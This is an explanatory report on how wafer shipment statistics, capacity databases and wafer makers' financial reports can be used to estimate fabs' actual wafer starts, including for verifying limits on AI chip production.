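# Estimating chip fab wafer starts from silicon wafer shipment statistics

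## What are wafer shipments and wafer starts, and why compare them?

Most computer chips are made on silicon wafers, which are thin, round slices of very pure crystalline silicon. Specialist companies make the bare wafers and sell them to chip plants, called fabs. A fab builds many copies of a chip side by side on each wafer, from a few dozen of the largest processors to many thousands of the smallest chips.

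Wafer shipments are the bare wafers that wafer makers have sent to their customers. Wafer starts are the bare wafers that a fab has put into the first step of processing, and they are the usual measure of how busy the fab is. Shipment figures are much easier to find, because SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, publishes a worldwide total every quarter, while most chip makers do not disclose their actual starts. Shipments can be used to estimate starts roughly, since a fab cannot start a wafer that it has not received. The two figures can differ because a fab may store a wafer for months before starting it, and some wafers never become chips.

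### From the wafer maker to the finished chip

A wafer maker melts purified silicon, touches a seed crystal to the melt and slowly pulls out a single large crystal, called an ingot. The maker then slices the ingot, grinds the slices flat, polishes them and washes them, according to a diagram in *会社案内パンフレット*, the company brochure of SUMCO, one of the two big Japanese wafer makers. SUMCO's *Phoenix Plant* describes an American factory that works with ingots up to 200mm across and cuts them into slices around 1mm thick.

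Most wafers leave the factory in one of two forms. A polished wafer has been polished chemically and mechanically to leave its surface "virtually perfect" (Siltronic, *Polished wafers*). An epitaxial wafer is a polished wafer on which the maker has grown a thin layer of crystalline silicon, which can have different properties from the silicon beneath (Siltronic, *Epitaxial wafers*). A wafer's type roughly indicates its use. Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists polished wafers for memory chips and epitaxial wafers for microprocessors. AI hardware needs both types. SEMI (2026) attributed the growth of shipments in 2025 to epitaxial wafers for logic chips (processors) and polished wafers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor in the same package.

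The totals in SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Shipment Statistics* cover wafers that makers have shipped to end users and exclude those still in the makers' warehouses. If a maker sends a 300mm polished wafer to a memory fab in September 2026, that wafer enters the third-quarter total.

At the fab, staff put the wafer in the storeroom, still in its sealed box. It is now part of the customer wafer inventory, the bare wafers that a chip maker has received but not yet started processing. Chip makers also hold stocks of finished chips, so a company that mentions "inventory" may mean either. The two can rise and fall at different times.

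In November the fab takes the wafer out and loads it into the first machine. This is the wafer start, and it falls in the fourth quarter. Over the following months the fab lays thin films on the wafer, prints circuit patterns on them with light and etches material away, repeating this cycle many times. The chip maker or a contractor then tests the chips, cuts them apart and packages them. If the wafer is complete in February 2027, its chips would be counted as finished in 2027 and might be counted as sold later still.

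In this example, the shipment, the start and the chips fall in three different quarters. If the storeroom had been nearly empty in September, the fab might have started the wafer within days, and the shipment and the start would have fallen in the same quarter. Only the wait in the storeroom separates a delivery from a start, because the months of processing come afterwards and delay only the chips.

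Actual wafer starts are easy to confuse with capacity, which often goes by the same name. In the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a study of the world's fabs, "wafer starts per month" means the maximum number of wafers that a fab can process in a month. A fab with a capacity of 100,000 that starts 80,000 appears there as 100,000. Its utilization, the ratio of starts to capacity, is 80%. The OECD notes that its measure does not depend on the type of chip, the size of the chip or the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). The same is true of actual starts, so an outsider who knows that a fab started 80,000 wafers still can't tell how many working chips came out or what kind they were.

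### Square inches, wafers and equivalents

SEMI reports shipments by area, in millions of square inches (MSI), because wafers come in several sizes. The common diameters are 150mm, 200mm and 300mm, also called 6-inch, 8-inch and 12-inch. Advanced processors and memory use 300mm wafers. Fabs count their starts in wafers per month, and studies that compare different kinds of fabs usually convert these counts to 200mm equivalents, as the OECD does. A 300mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200mm wafer.

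Shipments in the most recent quarter, the third of 2026, came to 3,756 million square inches (MSI), according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026), a trade-press report of SEMI's release. A 300mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, or 109.6 square inches. Dividing 3,756 million by 109.6 gives the equivalent of about 34 million 300mm wafers for the quarter, or 11.4 million a month. The table converts the same area to wafers of each diameter.

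| Diameter | Area in square inches | In 200mm equivalents | Wafers a month if all 3,756 MSI had this diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150mm | 27.4 | 0.56 | 45.7 million |
| 200mm | 48.7 | 1 | 25.7 million |
| 300mm | 109.6 | 2.25 | 11.4 million |

Real shipments include a mixture of wafer sizes, so the number of 300mm wafers must have been below 11.4 million a month and the total across all sizes above it. A fab that can start 100,000 wafers of 300mm a month appears as 225,000 in a table of 200mm equivalents, so a reader who misses the label will be wrong by more than a factor of two, even before accounting for inventory.

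### The identity that links deliveries to starts

Every wafer that a fab receives in a given period is, at the end of it, either still in the storeroom or gone from it. The wafers that have gone went either into chip production or to some other use. Allowing for the wafers that were in the storeroom at the beginning, this gives:

Production starts = deliveries − increase in customer wafer inventory − wafers used for other purposes

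If inventory has shrunk, the increase is negative, so subtracting it adds to the starts. The equation makes no assumptions about how fabs behave. It holds exactly for a single fab, a company or a country over any period, provided that all the terms cover the same wafers and that deliveries exclude wafers the buyer passed on to someone else.

Changes in inventory can make wafer shipments rise or fall while production starts stay the same. For example, a fab begins the year with 200,000 bare wafers in stock and uses 100,000 a month, 95,000 for production and 5,000 for other purposes. Its stock would last two months, which analysts call two months of inventory. In January the fab receives 120,000 wafers and its stock rises by 20,000, so production starts are 120,000 − 20,000 − 5,000 = 95,000. In February it receives only 80,000 and its stock falls by 20,000, so production starts are again 80,000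 + 20,000 − 5,000 = 95,000.

Deliveries fell by a third from January to February, although the fab started the same number of wafers in both months. Estimating starts from deliveries would have given a figure 26% too high in January and 16% too low in February. Over the two months, the inventory errors cancel because the stock returned to its original level, leaving only the 10,000 wafers for other purposes as an error. If the fab had instead decided to hold three months of inventory from then on, the extra 100,000 wafers would have been counted in deliveries but never in starts.

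Fabs run blank wafers through their machines to check that a film has the right thickness or that a chamber is free of dust, particularly after maintenance, and they use others to try out new processes. SEMI's shipment totals include new wafers sold for these tests. A fab can also have used test wafers stripped and repolished instead of buying new ones. These reclaimed wafers are a separate product, which SEMI leaves out of its annual shipment forecast.

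Packaging also uses wafers. Some become interposers, slabs of silicon that carry the wiring between a processor and its memory, and others support finished wafers while a machine grinds them thin. The Finnish wafer maker Okmetic offers 300mm wafers for bonding and thinning, interposers and HBM in *300 mm Epitaxial (EPI) silicon wafers*, and Evertiq reports that bonding and advanced packaging helped support demand for 300mm polished wafers in the third quarter of 2026. Interposer wafers are harder to classify than test wafers because they go through some of the same steps as chip wafers. A company might reasonably record them as wafer starts, although they produce no processors or memory chips. An estimate has to use one convention consistently.

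Breakage covers bare wafers that the fab breaks or rejects before the first processing step. A wafer that cracks during processing has already been counted as a production start, so it is a yield loss.

These uses probably vary less sharply from quarter to quarter than inventories can, so deducting a fixed percentage for them may be tolerable when estimating wafer starts at an established fab. The estimate would be less reliable for a new fab, which can use many test wafers before it sells any chips. It would also become less accurate over the years if packaging kept taking a larger share of wafers.

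### Why a party to an agreement would want the comparison

Governments that agreed to limit AI chip production would need a way to check each other's compliance. A country could cheat by declaring its fabs truthfully but under-reporting their output. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests several ways to catch this, including monitoring fabs for undeclared purchases of chip-making materials. To find fabs that a country has not declared at all, Baker proposes monitoring suppliers' sales. Baker uses these measures to illustrate what methods from nuclear arms control could do, and does not recommend them as policy.

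Bare wafers seem like a good material to monitor because fabs cannot make silicon chips without them and few companies sell them. According to an estimate in Siltronic's annual report, Siltronic and its four main competitors meet roughly 75% of world demand. Siltronic also sells mainly to chip makers, without dealers in between. A verifier could learn a lot from a handful of suppliers' records without entering a fab or seeing a chip design, both of which chip makers guard closely. The verifier would still need to cover the remaining quarter of the market.

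Supplier records do not show how the customer's stock changes. If deliveries to the fab in the earlier example stopped, the 200,000 wafers in its storeroom would let it run at full speed for two months, while the records would show no wafers arriving. Outsiders could also overestimate production, because a fab that received far more wafers than its declared output required might be hiding production or might be stockpiling for fear of a shortage. A fab's wafer starts in a given period cannot exceed the wafers delivered in that period plus its stock at the start, and an outsider knows only the deliveries.

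A verifier also can't assume that stocks stay level. SEMI named inventory adjustments as one reason for slow shipments in the first quarter of 2025, when shipments of 300mm wafers grew by 6% year on year while those of smaller wafers declined. Siltronic warns that a change in the markets for electronic goods may take more than six months to affect its own production. Part of that delay may well come from customers using up wafers they already have.

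Shipments swing enough for this to matter. In SEMI's quarterly series, they fell 24%, from 3,741 MSI in the third quarter of 2022 to 2,834 MSI in the first quarter of 2024. On the all-300mm conversion, that is a fall from 11.4 million wafers a month to 8.6 million. The shipment figures would be the same whether fabs started that many fewer wafers or kept closer to their old pace by using up wafers they had in stock.

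## What do the published figures on shipments and starts count?

SEMI publishes its worldwide shipment total about a month after each quarter ends. A regular survey also covered wafer starts until it closed in 2012, and outsiders now have to infer starts from capacity databases, company reports and a US government index. These sources cover different companies and measure different stages of production, so a gap between two of them does not necessarily mean that wafers are unaccounted for.

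### Who reports to SEMI

The shipment figures come from the wafer makers. SEMI's Silicon Manufacturers Group (SMG) is open to SEMI members that make wafers, single-crystal silicon or polycrystalline silicon, the purified material that is melted to grow the crystals. Its chairmen have included managers from Okmetic, the Taiwanese maker GlobalWafers and the two big Japanese makers, SUMCO and Shin-Etsu Handotai (from its American arm). SEMI says companies in its data programmes submit confidential figures, which it checks and adds up before sending the participants a market-level report. For wafers, the programme collects shipments monthly and revenues quarterly.

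SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Start Recovery in Late 2024* (2025) defines the shipment total as the polished, epitaxial and non-polished wafers that manufacturers have shipped to end users for semiconductor uses. Polished wafers include virgin (new) test wafers. The total excludes wafers for solar cells. Because it covers only shipments to end users, it should avoid counting a wafer twice when one wafer maker sells it to another for finishing.

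SEMI has not always been consistent about whether its figures include non-polished wafers. In *Revenues Improve but Remain Well Below 2007 Peak* (2018), the footnote to the table excludes them, but the text a few lines below includes them in "all data cited in this release", so it is unclear which definition applies to the table's figures for 2007 to 2017. The more recent releases consistently include non-polished wafers.

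SEMI does not say in its annual releases whether the total includes reclaimed wafers. It probably doesn't, since SEMI specifies virgin test wafers and shipments by wafer manufacturers, and leaves reclaimed wafers out of its forecast. If the total excludes them, a fab that switches from new test wafers to reclaimed ones will reduce shipments without changing its production starts.

How SEMI treats wafer makers that do not report is a bigger uncertainty, especially for China, which has been building up its own wafer industry. A Chinese maker that belongs to SEMI can join the group, but SEMI does not name the participants in its description of the programme or state whether it adds an estimate for companies that stay out. SEMI says most of its data programmes cover over 80% of the industry in question, but it gives no figure for wafers. Siltronic estimates that five companies meet roughly 75%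 of world demand, which is compatible with coverage of over 80% if some smaller makers also report.

Incomplete coverage distorts growth rates little as long as the share of shipments covered stays constant. But if true world shipments rise from 100 to 110 while the share of non-reporting makers grows from 10% to 15%, reported shipments rise only from 90 to 93.5, or about 4%. Fast growth among Chinese makers outside the programme would have this effect, and readers could not detect it from the published total.

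SEMI sorts wafer shipments by the region that receives them: North America, Japan, Europe, Taiwan and "Other Pacific". It lists China and South Korea separately in its programmes for chip-making equipment and electronic gases, but not for wafers, so even a participant in the wafer programme apparently cannot read deliveries to Chinese fabs directly from the regional totals.

### Shipments and revenue since 2020

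The annual figures below come from SEMI's 2025 release, its *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Set New Records in 2022* (2023) and, for the latest year, the results it published in February 2026. The last column shows the average price, calculated as revenue divided by area.

| Year | Area (MSI) | Change in area | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per square inch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12,407 | | 11.2 | $0.90 |
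| 2021 | 14,165 | +14.2% | 12.6 | $0.89 |
| 2022 | 14,713 | +3.9% | 13.8 | $0.94 |
| 2023 | 12,602 | −14.3% | 12.3 | $0.98 |
| 2024 | 12,266 | −2.7% | 11.5 | $0.94 |
| 2025 | 12,973 | +5.8% | 11.4 | $0.88 |

Revenue, which every listed wafer maker publishes, is an unreliable substitute for volume because the two can move in opposite directions. In 2025, area grew by 5.8% while revenue fell by 1.2%, so the average price per square inch fell by more than 6%. SEMI attributed the weak revenue mostly to chips for traditional uses, where neither demand nor prices had recovered. An analyst who assumed that volume had moved in line with revenue would have estimated about 12,120 MSI for 2025, which is too low by 850 MSI, or nearly 8 million 300mm wafers.

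Revenue can also understate a downturn. In 2023 it fell by about 11%, while area fell by 14%. Over longer periods the two can move in opposite directions. Between 2007 and 2016, annual area rose by 24% while revenue fell by 40%, from $12.1 billion to $7.2 billion. The average price depends on the mix of wafers as well as on the market, because an epitaxial wafer goes through an extra processing step and a buyer would expect to pay more for it.

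Quarterly figures are more useful than annual ones for following fabs, but first quarters tend to be weak. Evertiq's *Global silicon wafer shipments grew 13% YoY in 1Q26* (2026) describes the 4.7% drop from the previous quarter as typical seasonality and reports that shipments were 13.1% higher than a year earlier. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter of the previous year removes most of this seasonal effect.

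In the next table, the figure for the first quarter of 2022 is calculated from the 1% growth that SEMI (2022) reported for the second quarter, and the fourth-quarter figure is the annual total minus the other three quarters. The averages for 2023 and for two quarters of 2024 also come from annual totals. The last column converts the area to 300mm wafers, as if all shipments had that diameter.

| Quarter | Area (MSI) | 300mm equivalents a month (million) |
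|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | about 3,670 | 11.2 |
| Q2 2022 | 3,704 | 11.3 |
| Q3 2022 | 3,741 | 11.4 |
| Q4 2022 | about 3,600 | 10.9 |
| 2023, average quarter | 3,150 | 9.6 |
| Q1 2024 | 2,834 | 8.6 |
| Q2 and Q4 2024, average | 3,109 | 9.5 |
| Q3 2024 | 3,214 | 9.8 |
| Q1 2025 | 2,896 | 8.8 |
| Q2 2025 | 3,327 | 10.1 |
| Q3 2025 | 3,313 | 10.1 |
| Q4 2025 | 3,437 | 10.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 3,275 | 10.0 |
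| Q2 2026 | 3,573 | 10.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 3,756 | 11.4 |

Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were slightly above the table's previous high, in the third quarter of 2022, so recovery took four years by this measure. But in July 2026, SEMI (2026) still described industrial and automotive demand as recovering, and noted that memory prices were holding back demand for PCs and smartphones. The world total can therefore return to its old level with a different mix of chips.

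In October 2026 SEMI forecast shipments of 14,420 MSI for 2026 and 17,034 MSI for 2029, according to DoNews' *SEMI预测2026年全球硅晶圆出货量增11.8%* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news brief. The 2026 figure would be an 11.8% increase and the second-highest annual total ever. These forecasts are plausible. Shipments in the first three quarters of 2026 add up to 10,604 MSI, so meeting the forecast for the year would take about 3,816 MSI in the fourth quarter, only 1.6% more than in the third. A year earlier SEMI had forecast 12,824 MSI for 2025, and the actual total was 1.2% higher.

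The forecasts seem to start from a slightly smaller base than the annual statistics. Growth of 11.8% to 14,420 MSI implies a 2025 total of about 12,900 MSI, but SEMI reported 12,973. The October 2025 forecast implies about 12,170 MSI for 2024, compared with a reported 12,266. These differences of 0.6% and 0.8% may be because the forecasts leave out a minor category, such as non-polished wafers. They are too small to matter for most purposes, but a series that joins forecasts to past shipments should show a small artificial step where the two meet.

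### What subscribers can see

The public total combines all wafer sizes, but an estimate for AI chips needs the figure for 300mm wafers alone. SEMI's quarterly *Silicon Wafer Market Monitor*, which costs non-members $8,950 for one user, breaks shipments down by region and diameter. It also covers silicon inventory and has a chapter on wafer starts by device type. A subscriber therefore seems able to buy data for most of the terms in the equation that links deliveries to starts.

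The figures for wafer starts are SEMI's estimates. SEMI uses what it calls a bottom-up method, in which its analysts work company by company from public announcements, filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and visits to suppliers. Estimates for companies that disclose little must involve a good deal of judgment.

The analysts' sources also matter. In the datasheet for its *Silicon Wafer Market Monitor* (2022), SEMI wrote that it typically verified information with the device manufacturer, which knows its own starts. According to the current product page, SEMI checks with materials suppliers instead. A wafer maker knows what it has delivered but can often only guess what the customer has done with the wafers. If SEMI's estimates of starts rely on suppliers' knowledge of deliveries, comparing those estimates with shipments is partly circular, and close agreement would prove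 little. SEMI may simply have changed some standard wording, but a verifier would need to ask before relying on the data.

### The survey that counted starts

For most of the 1990s and 2000s, chip makers reported their actual starts to the Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS) programme. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, published the results each quarter. SICAS gave capacity and starts per week, so readers could see utilization directly, and it split the figures by chip type and circuit feature size.

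For example, Semiconductor Digest (2006) reported that in the second quarter of 2006, foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, started about 264,000 wafers a week in 200mm equivalents and used 94.2% of their capacity. Across the industry, production lines for features below 0.12 micron, the finest at the time, ran at about 97% of capacity. A verifier interested in AI chips would want the same figure for today's most advanced lines, along with the number of wafer starts behind it.

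Participation in SICAS was voluntary and declined over time. Bill McClean, president of the research firm IC Insights, estimated in EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012) that SICAS covered 88% of the world's chip-making capacity when publication began in the 1990s, and 70% by early 2011. Then the Taiwanese foundries TSMC and UMC and the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya left, and coverage fell to about 57%. The SIA issued its last report, for the fourth quarter of 2011, in February 2012.

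TSMC's spokeswoman told EE Times that the company regarded detailed capacity information, such as capacity by type of technology, as a trade secret. UMC left the survey because TSMC had. It would have been the only Taiwanese foundry remaining, and its spokesman said the results would have come from "a data pool of one". Combining companies' figures protects their secrets only when each category includes enough companies. A handful of manufacturers now make the most advanced chips, so they would have even more reason to object to a revived survey on the same grounds.

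The departures also made most comparisons between the later 2011 data and previous quarters invalid, according to Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011). Analysts could partly restore comparability by adding back the wafer data that TSMC and UMC published in their quarterly results, but they could not restore the breakdown that TSMC had stopped supplying.

### Shipments and starts in the second quarter of 2006

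SICAS and SEMI's shipment series overlapped for years, which makes it possible to test one against the other. In the second quarter of 2006, the companies in SICAS had a total capacity of 1,876,100 wafers a week in 200mm equivalents, including capacity for discretes (simple one-function components such as single transistors). They used 91.4% of it. A quarter has 13 weeks and a 200mm wafer has an area of 48.7 square inches, so:

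1,876,100 × 0.914 = 1.715 million starts a week

1.715 million × 13 = 22.3 million starts in the quarter

22.3 million × 48.7 square inches = about 1,085 MSI

SEMI's total for the same quarter was 1,966 MSI, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Silicon wafer shipments increase in second quarter 2006*. Three months later, Silicon Semiconductor's *Silicon wafer shipments increase in third quarter 2006* gave the same total, so SEMI had not revised it. Chip makers' reported starts thus accounted for only 55% of the silicon that wafer makers shipped.

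Companies missing from the SICAS figures explain a large part of the gap. Coverage in 2006 was presumably somewhere between the 88% of the early years and the 70% of early 2011. Scaling up from 70% gives worldwide starts of 1,550 MSI, or 79% of shipments, while scaling up from 88% gives 1,233 MSI, or 63%. That leaves between 21% and 37% of shipments unexplained. This assumes that companies outside SICAS were as busy as those inside it, but even if every outside fab had run at full capacity, starts at 70% coverage would come to only 81% of shipments.

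Growing inventories could in principle account for the rest. At the lower end, the unexplained area is 416 MSI, about 0.8 months of production at 1,550 MSI a quarter. Fabs might add that much stock in one quarter, but doing so every quarter for a year would leave them with more than three months of extra stock.

The ratio was also 55% in the previous quarter. SICAS recorded a 4.6% rise in starts between the first and second quarters, which puts first-quarter starts at about 1,038 MSI, compared with shipments of 1,884 MSI. Because the gap stayed the same size, it looks more like a lasting difference in what the two series count than a burst of stockpiling.

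New test wafers are the most obvious explanation for the difference. SEMI includes them, but chip makers reporting their production would have had little reason to. Non-polished wafers, breakage before the first processing step and wafers for other purposes would add to the difference. Neither SEMI nor SICAS published a breakdown showing how much each contributed. Dividing world shipments by the area of a wafer therefore overestimates production starts, possibly by a fifth or more, even when inventories are level. That fraction comes from an old comparison with uncertain coverage, so it can't serve as a correction factor for 2026.

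Changes in shipments and starts matched better than their levels did. From the first to the second quarter, shipments rose by 4.4% and starts by 4.6%. The match was less close over the year from the second quarter of 2005, when shipments grew by about 22% and starts for integrated circuits, which made up 93% of the SICAS total, grew by 16.8%. Stock-building and faster growth at companies outside the survey could each explain some of the five-percentage-point difference. This was also an easy period for the method because fabs were more than 90% full and demand was rising, so these two quarters don't show how well shipments would have tracked starts in a slump.

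### What can stand in for starts today

Commercial databases of fabs have the widest coverage. The 2026 edition of SEMI's *World Fab Forecast Report* lists 1,622 facilities and production lines, 146 of them planned. The research firm TechInsights sells a similar database for fabs that use 300mm wafers. In these databases, as in the OECD's study, "wafer starts" means capacity, the number of wafers a fab could start in a given period.

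Capacity can far exceed actual starts. Design & Reuse reported SEMI's forecast that world capacity would reach 30 million wafers a month in 2024. If these are 200mm equivalents, the usual unit, a full year at that capacity would consume about 17,500 million square inches (MSI) of silicon. SEMI reported shipments of 12,266 MSI for 2024, about 70% of that amount. Fabs could also have used stored wafers and wafers from makers outside SEMI's statistics, but an analyst who treated capacity as actual starts would probably still have overestimated world production by a wide margin.

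The OECD worked with both companies' capacity data and warned that neither provider's was fully complete or accurate. Fabs often have lines for other materials, such as silicon carbide, and the databases do not show what share of a fab's wafers is silicon. SEMI also assigns each fab a single feature size, often the smallest it can make. A fab that uses only part of its capacity for advanced processors may therefore be counted as entirely advanced, which would inflate an estimate of the wafers available for AI chips.

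The OECD found the data especially doubtful for China, because companies there have little incentive to reveal their capacity while other governments complain of overproduction. In some cases the database providers added investments in Chinese fabs only after the press had reported them. The OECD concluded that it had probably underestimated Chinese capacity. Such an undercount would be a problem for a verifier, because the databases are least reliable about plants whose owners prefer not to disclose them.

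The foundries TSMC and UMC have published their capacity and the number of finished wafers they deliver to customers. They call these deliveries "wafer shipments", but SEMI's statistics count bare wafers, which arrive at a fab months before the processed wafers leave it. In Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising* (2014), the research firm Semiconductor Intelligence estimated utilization by dividing the two foundries' combined deliveries by their combined capacity. The result was 35% in the first quarter of 2009 and over 100% in the second and third quarters of 2014.

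A fab cannot start more wafers than its capacity allows, so a figure above 100% shows that the ratio measures something other than starts as a share of capacity. Semiconductor Intelligence attributed the discrepancy to differences in definition and timing. Finished output depends on starts from months earlier, minus wafers scrapped during production. Foundries can also hold finished wafers and deliver them in a later quarter.

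The delay matters most when production changes suddenly. Suppose a fab can start 100,000 wafers a month and needs three months to process each one. It runs at full capacity until the end of March, then cuts its starts to 60,000 a month. From April to June it still finishes nearly 100,000 wafers a month, because it started them from January to March. A capacity database also lists 100,000. If the wafer maker keeps delivering 100,000 bare wafers a month under an existing contract, then output, listed capacity and deliveries will all overstate starts by about two-thirds, and the fab's stock of unused wafers will grow by 40,000 a month.

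The US Federal Reserve publishes a utilization index for semiconductor factories in the United States, regardless of who owns them. It measures production as a share of capacity and doesn't give wafer counts. In 2014 Semiconductor Intelligence could not find out which companies contributed to it, or how many. The index was close to 70% that year, while the utilization figure for TSMC and UMC was above 100%.

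Semiconductor Intelligence assumed that worldwide utilization lay between the American index and the ratio for TSMC and UMC. The last SICAS report suggests that this was unsafe, because utilization was evidently higher than either measure among the remaining participants, which made up more than half of the world's capacity. Their utilization was 86.2% in the fourth quarter of 2011. By then the ratio for TSMC and UMC had slipped below 80%, and the American index was falling from 84% at the start of 2011 to below 70% in early 2012.

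## What do wafer makers' financial reports reveal about deliveries?

Wafer makers' financial reports cover individual companies, unlike SEMI's totals, and often come out within weeks of the end of a quarter. They mostly give amounts of money, so an analyst has to estimate the number of wafers from those figures and then judge whether the makers shipped them because fabs needed them.

### The five large makers

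Five companies meet roughly 75% of world wafer demand, by Siltronic's estimate: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. Revenue gives a rough share for three of them. SUMCO's sales in 2025 were ¥409.6 billion, according to Japan IR's *Fiscal Year Ending December 2025 Earnings Presentation* (2026), and Siltronic's were €1,346.7 million. GlobalWafers' revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was NT$44.07 billion, 4.4% less than a year earlier, according to Quartr's *GlobalWafers Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That implies NT$46.1 billion for the same months of 2025, or about NT$61.5 billion for the full year at the same pace.

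The size of the total market is less certain. SEMI reported wafer revenue of $11.4 billion for 2025, while TechInsights' *Silicon Wafer 300mm Drives Long-Term Growth* gives $13.4 billion. The shares below use exchange rates of about ¥150 and NT$31 to the dollar and $1.13 to the euro.

| Maker | 2025 revenue ($ billion) | Share of SEMI's total | Share of TechInsights' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMCO | 2.7 | 24% | 20% |
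| GlobalWafers | 2.0 | 17% | 15% |
| Siltronic | 1.5 | 13% | 11% |
| Shin-Etsu and SK Siltron together, if the five have 75% | | about 20% | about 28% |

SEMI's total seems too small to fit the other figures. Quartr describes GlobalWafers as the world's third-largest supplier, so either Shin-Etsu or SK Siltron must be larger, and Shin-Etsu is the obvious candidate. If Shin-Etsu is larger, SEMI's total would leave SK Siltron with less than 3% of the market, which is implausibly little for one of the five largest makers. TechInsights' total is large enough to fit both companies. The comparison is rough because company revenue includes some other products (SUMCO also owns a polysilicon business) and Siltronic may have measured its 75% by area.

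Missing data from Chinese wafer makers could explain part of the difference between the two totals. In August 2025, SUMCO's chairman, Mayuki Hashimoto, told analysts that "data for China is not included in the market statistics" and that Chinese memory makers mostly use Chinese wafers (SUMCO, *Q2 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). He did not name the statistics, but he is in a good position to know about SEMI's because a SUMCO executive, Ginji Yada, chairs the SEMI group that compiles them. If he meant SEMI's totals, they leave out many of the wafers that a verifier interested in China would most want to count.

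### What the makers disclose

Of the five wafer makers, Shin-Etsu and SK Siltron have the least useful financial reports. Shin-Etsu's parent company reports wafers as part of a larger electronics materials segment, and SK Siltron is not publicly traded. The table compares the other three using their accounts and what they tell investors.

| | SUMCO | GlobalWafers | Siltronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume or area | Occasional growth rates; effect of volume on profit | Utilization of its own plants | Direction of change |
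| Prices | Effect of price on profit; contract and spot trends | Expected trend | Direction of change |
| Sales by region | Annual accounts; occasional remarks | Annual accounts; remarks on single plants | Annual accounts; names its three largest customers |
| Wafer size | Charts of the whole market for 200mm and 300mm | Utilization by diameter | Remarks on demand by diameter |
| Own inventory | Value, with wafers separate from materials | Value | Value, all kinds combined |
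| Customer prepayments | Not separate in its briefing slides | Expected trend | Balance every quarter |

None of the three routinely publishes the number of wafers it delivers. The most specific figures often come from briefings. According to Taiwan News, GlobalWafers' chair, Hsu Hsiu-lan, said the company's lines were running in late 2025 at above 95% of capacity for 300mm wafers, below 80% for 200mm and below 70% for 150mm. These rates are for wafer factories and don't show how busy the customers' fabs were.

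Regional information is also patchy. SUMCO told analysts in August 2025 that the United States accounted for 7.5% of its sales. Siltronic named Intel, Samsung and TSMC as its largest customers in 2025, but each has fabs in more than one country. GlobalWafers reported record shipments from its new Texas plant and local demand above the plant's capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *環球晶前3季EPS近2025全年 德州新廠出貨創高、在地需求超越產能* (2026).

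Profit is a poor guide to deliveries. GlobalWafers' net profit nearly doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, while its revenue rose 8.8%, according to Quartr's *GlobalWafers (6488) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). A gain in the value of its Siltronic shares boosted the profit.

### From revenue to wafer area

Siltronic's third quarter of 2025 is a good test of how well wafer area can be estimated from revenue, because the company explained the change in sales in some detail. Siltronic (2025) reported sales of €300.3 million, down 8.7% from €329.1 million in the second quarter. It said that it had sold less wafer area, that the dollar had weakened from 1.13 to 1.17 per euro, and that prices had a slightly negative effect.

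The first step is to restate the second quarter's sales at the third quarter's exchange rate. Siltronic makes nearly 80% of its sales in dollars, so about €263.3 million of the €329.1 million was exposed to the change:

€263.3 million × 1.13 ÷ 1.17 = €254.3 million

Adding back the other €65.8 million gives €320.1 million. Currency alone therefore cut sales by €9 million, and the remaining fall is 6.2%.

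The next step is to adjust for price. Siltronic did not quantify "slightly negative", so the analyst has to choose a figure. If prices fell by 1%, second-quarter sales would have been €316.9 million at third-quarter prices. The last step is to adjust for product mix, the proportions of cheap and expensive wafers. The simplest assumption is that the mix did not change.

| Adjustment | Assumption | Q2 sales restated (€ million) | Change from Q2 to Q3 |
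|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 329.1 | −8.7% |
| Currency | 80% of sales in dollars | 320.1 | −6.2% |
| Price | Prices fell 1% | 316.9 | −5.2% |
| Product mix | No change | 316.9 | −5.2% |

The wafer area Siltronic delivered fell by an estimated 5%. The fall could have been between 2% and 8% if prices fell by 0% to 2% and changes in product mix moved the average price by up to 2% in either direction.

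A 2% effect from product mix is quite possible. Leading-edge wafers make up about 20% of SUMCO's 300mm revenue, according to a summary by the investment site Alpha Spread. If they cost 50% more per square inch than other 300mm wafers, a rise of five percentage points in their share of area would lift the average price by just over 2%, with no change in the total area. Siltronic's mix was also changing because in mid-2025 it closed its production line for wafers of up to 150mm.

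The currency step can be checked against the first half of 2026, for which Siltronic published its own estimate. The euro averaged 1.17 dollars, up from 1.09 a year earlier. With 80% of sales in dollars, the method predicts a 5.5% reduction in sales, but Siltronic (2026) put the effect at around 7%. The method gives about that figure if all sales moved with the dollar, perhaps because some of the other 20% were in currencies that also weakened. Treating all sales this way in the 2025 example would change the estimated fall in area from 5.2% to 4.6%, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about price and mix.

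In the same half-year, the wafer area Siltronic sold rose "significantly" even though its revenue fell by 6.9%, so an analyst who skipped the adjustments would have wrongly inferred a drop in deliveries. World shipments grew by 10%, from 6,223 to 6,848 MSI. If Siltronic's shipments grew at the same rate, its average price excluding currency effects must have fallen by about 9%, because of lower prices, a cheaper product mix and the closed line.

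Estimating the level of deliveries requires a much bigger assumption, the price per square inch. Siltronic's third-quarter sales were about $351 million. At the industry's average price for 2025, $0.88 per square inch on SEMI's figures, that is 400 MSI, or the equivalent of 1.2 million 300mm wafers a month. Dividing TechInsights' revenue total by SEMI's area gives an average price of $1.03, which lowers the estimate to 340 MSI, or 1.0 million wafers a month. Siltronic sells many advanced wafers, so its actual average price could be higher still. Revenue is therefore better for tracking changes in a maker's deliveries than for estimating their level.

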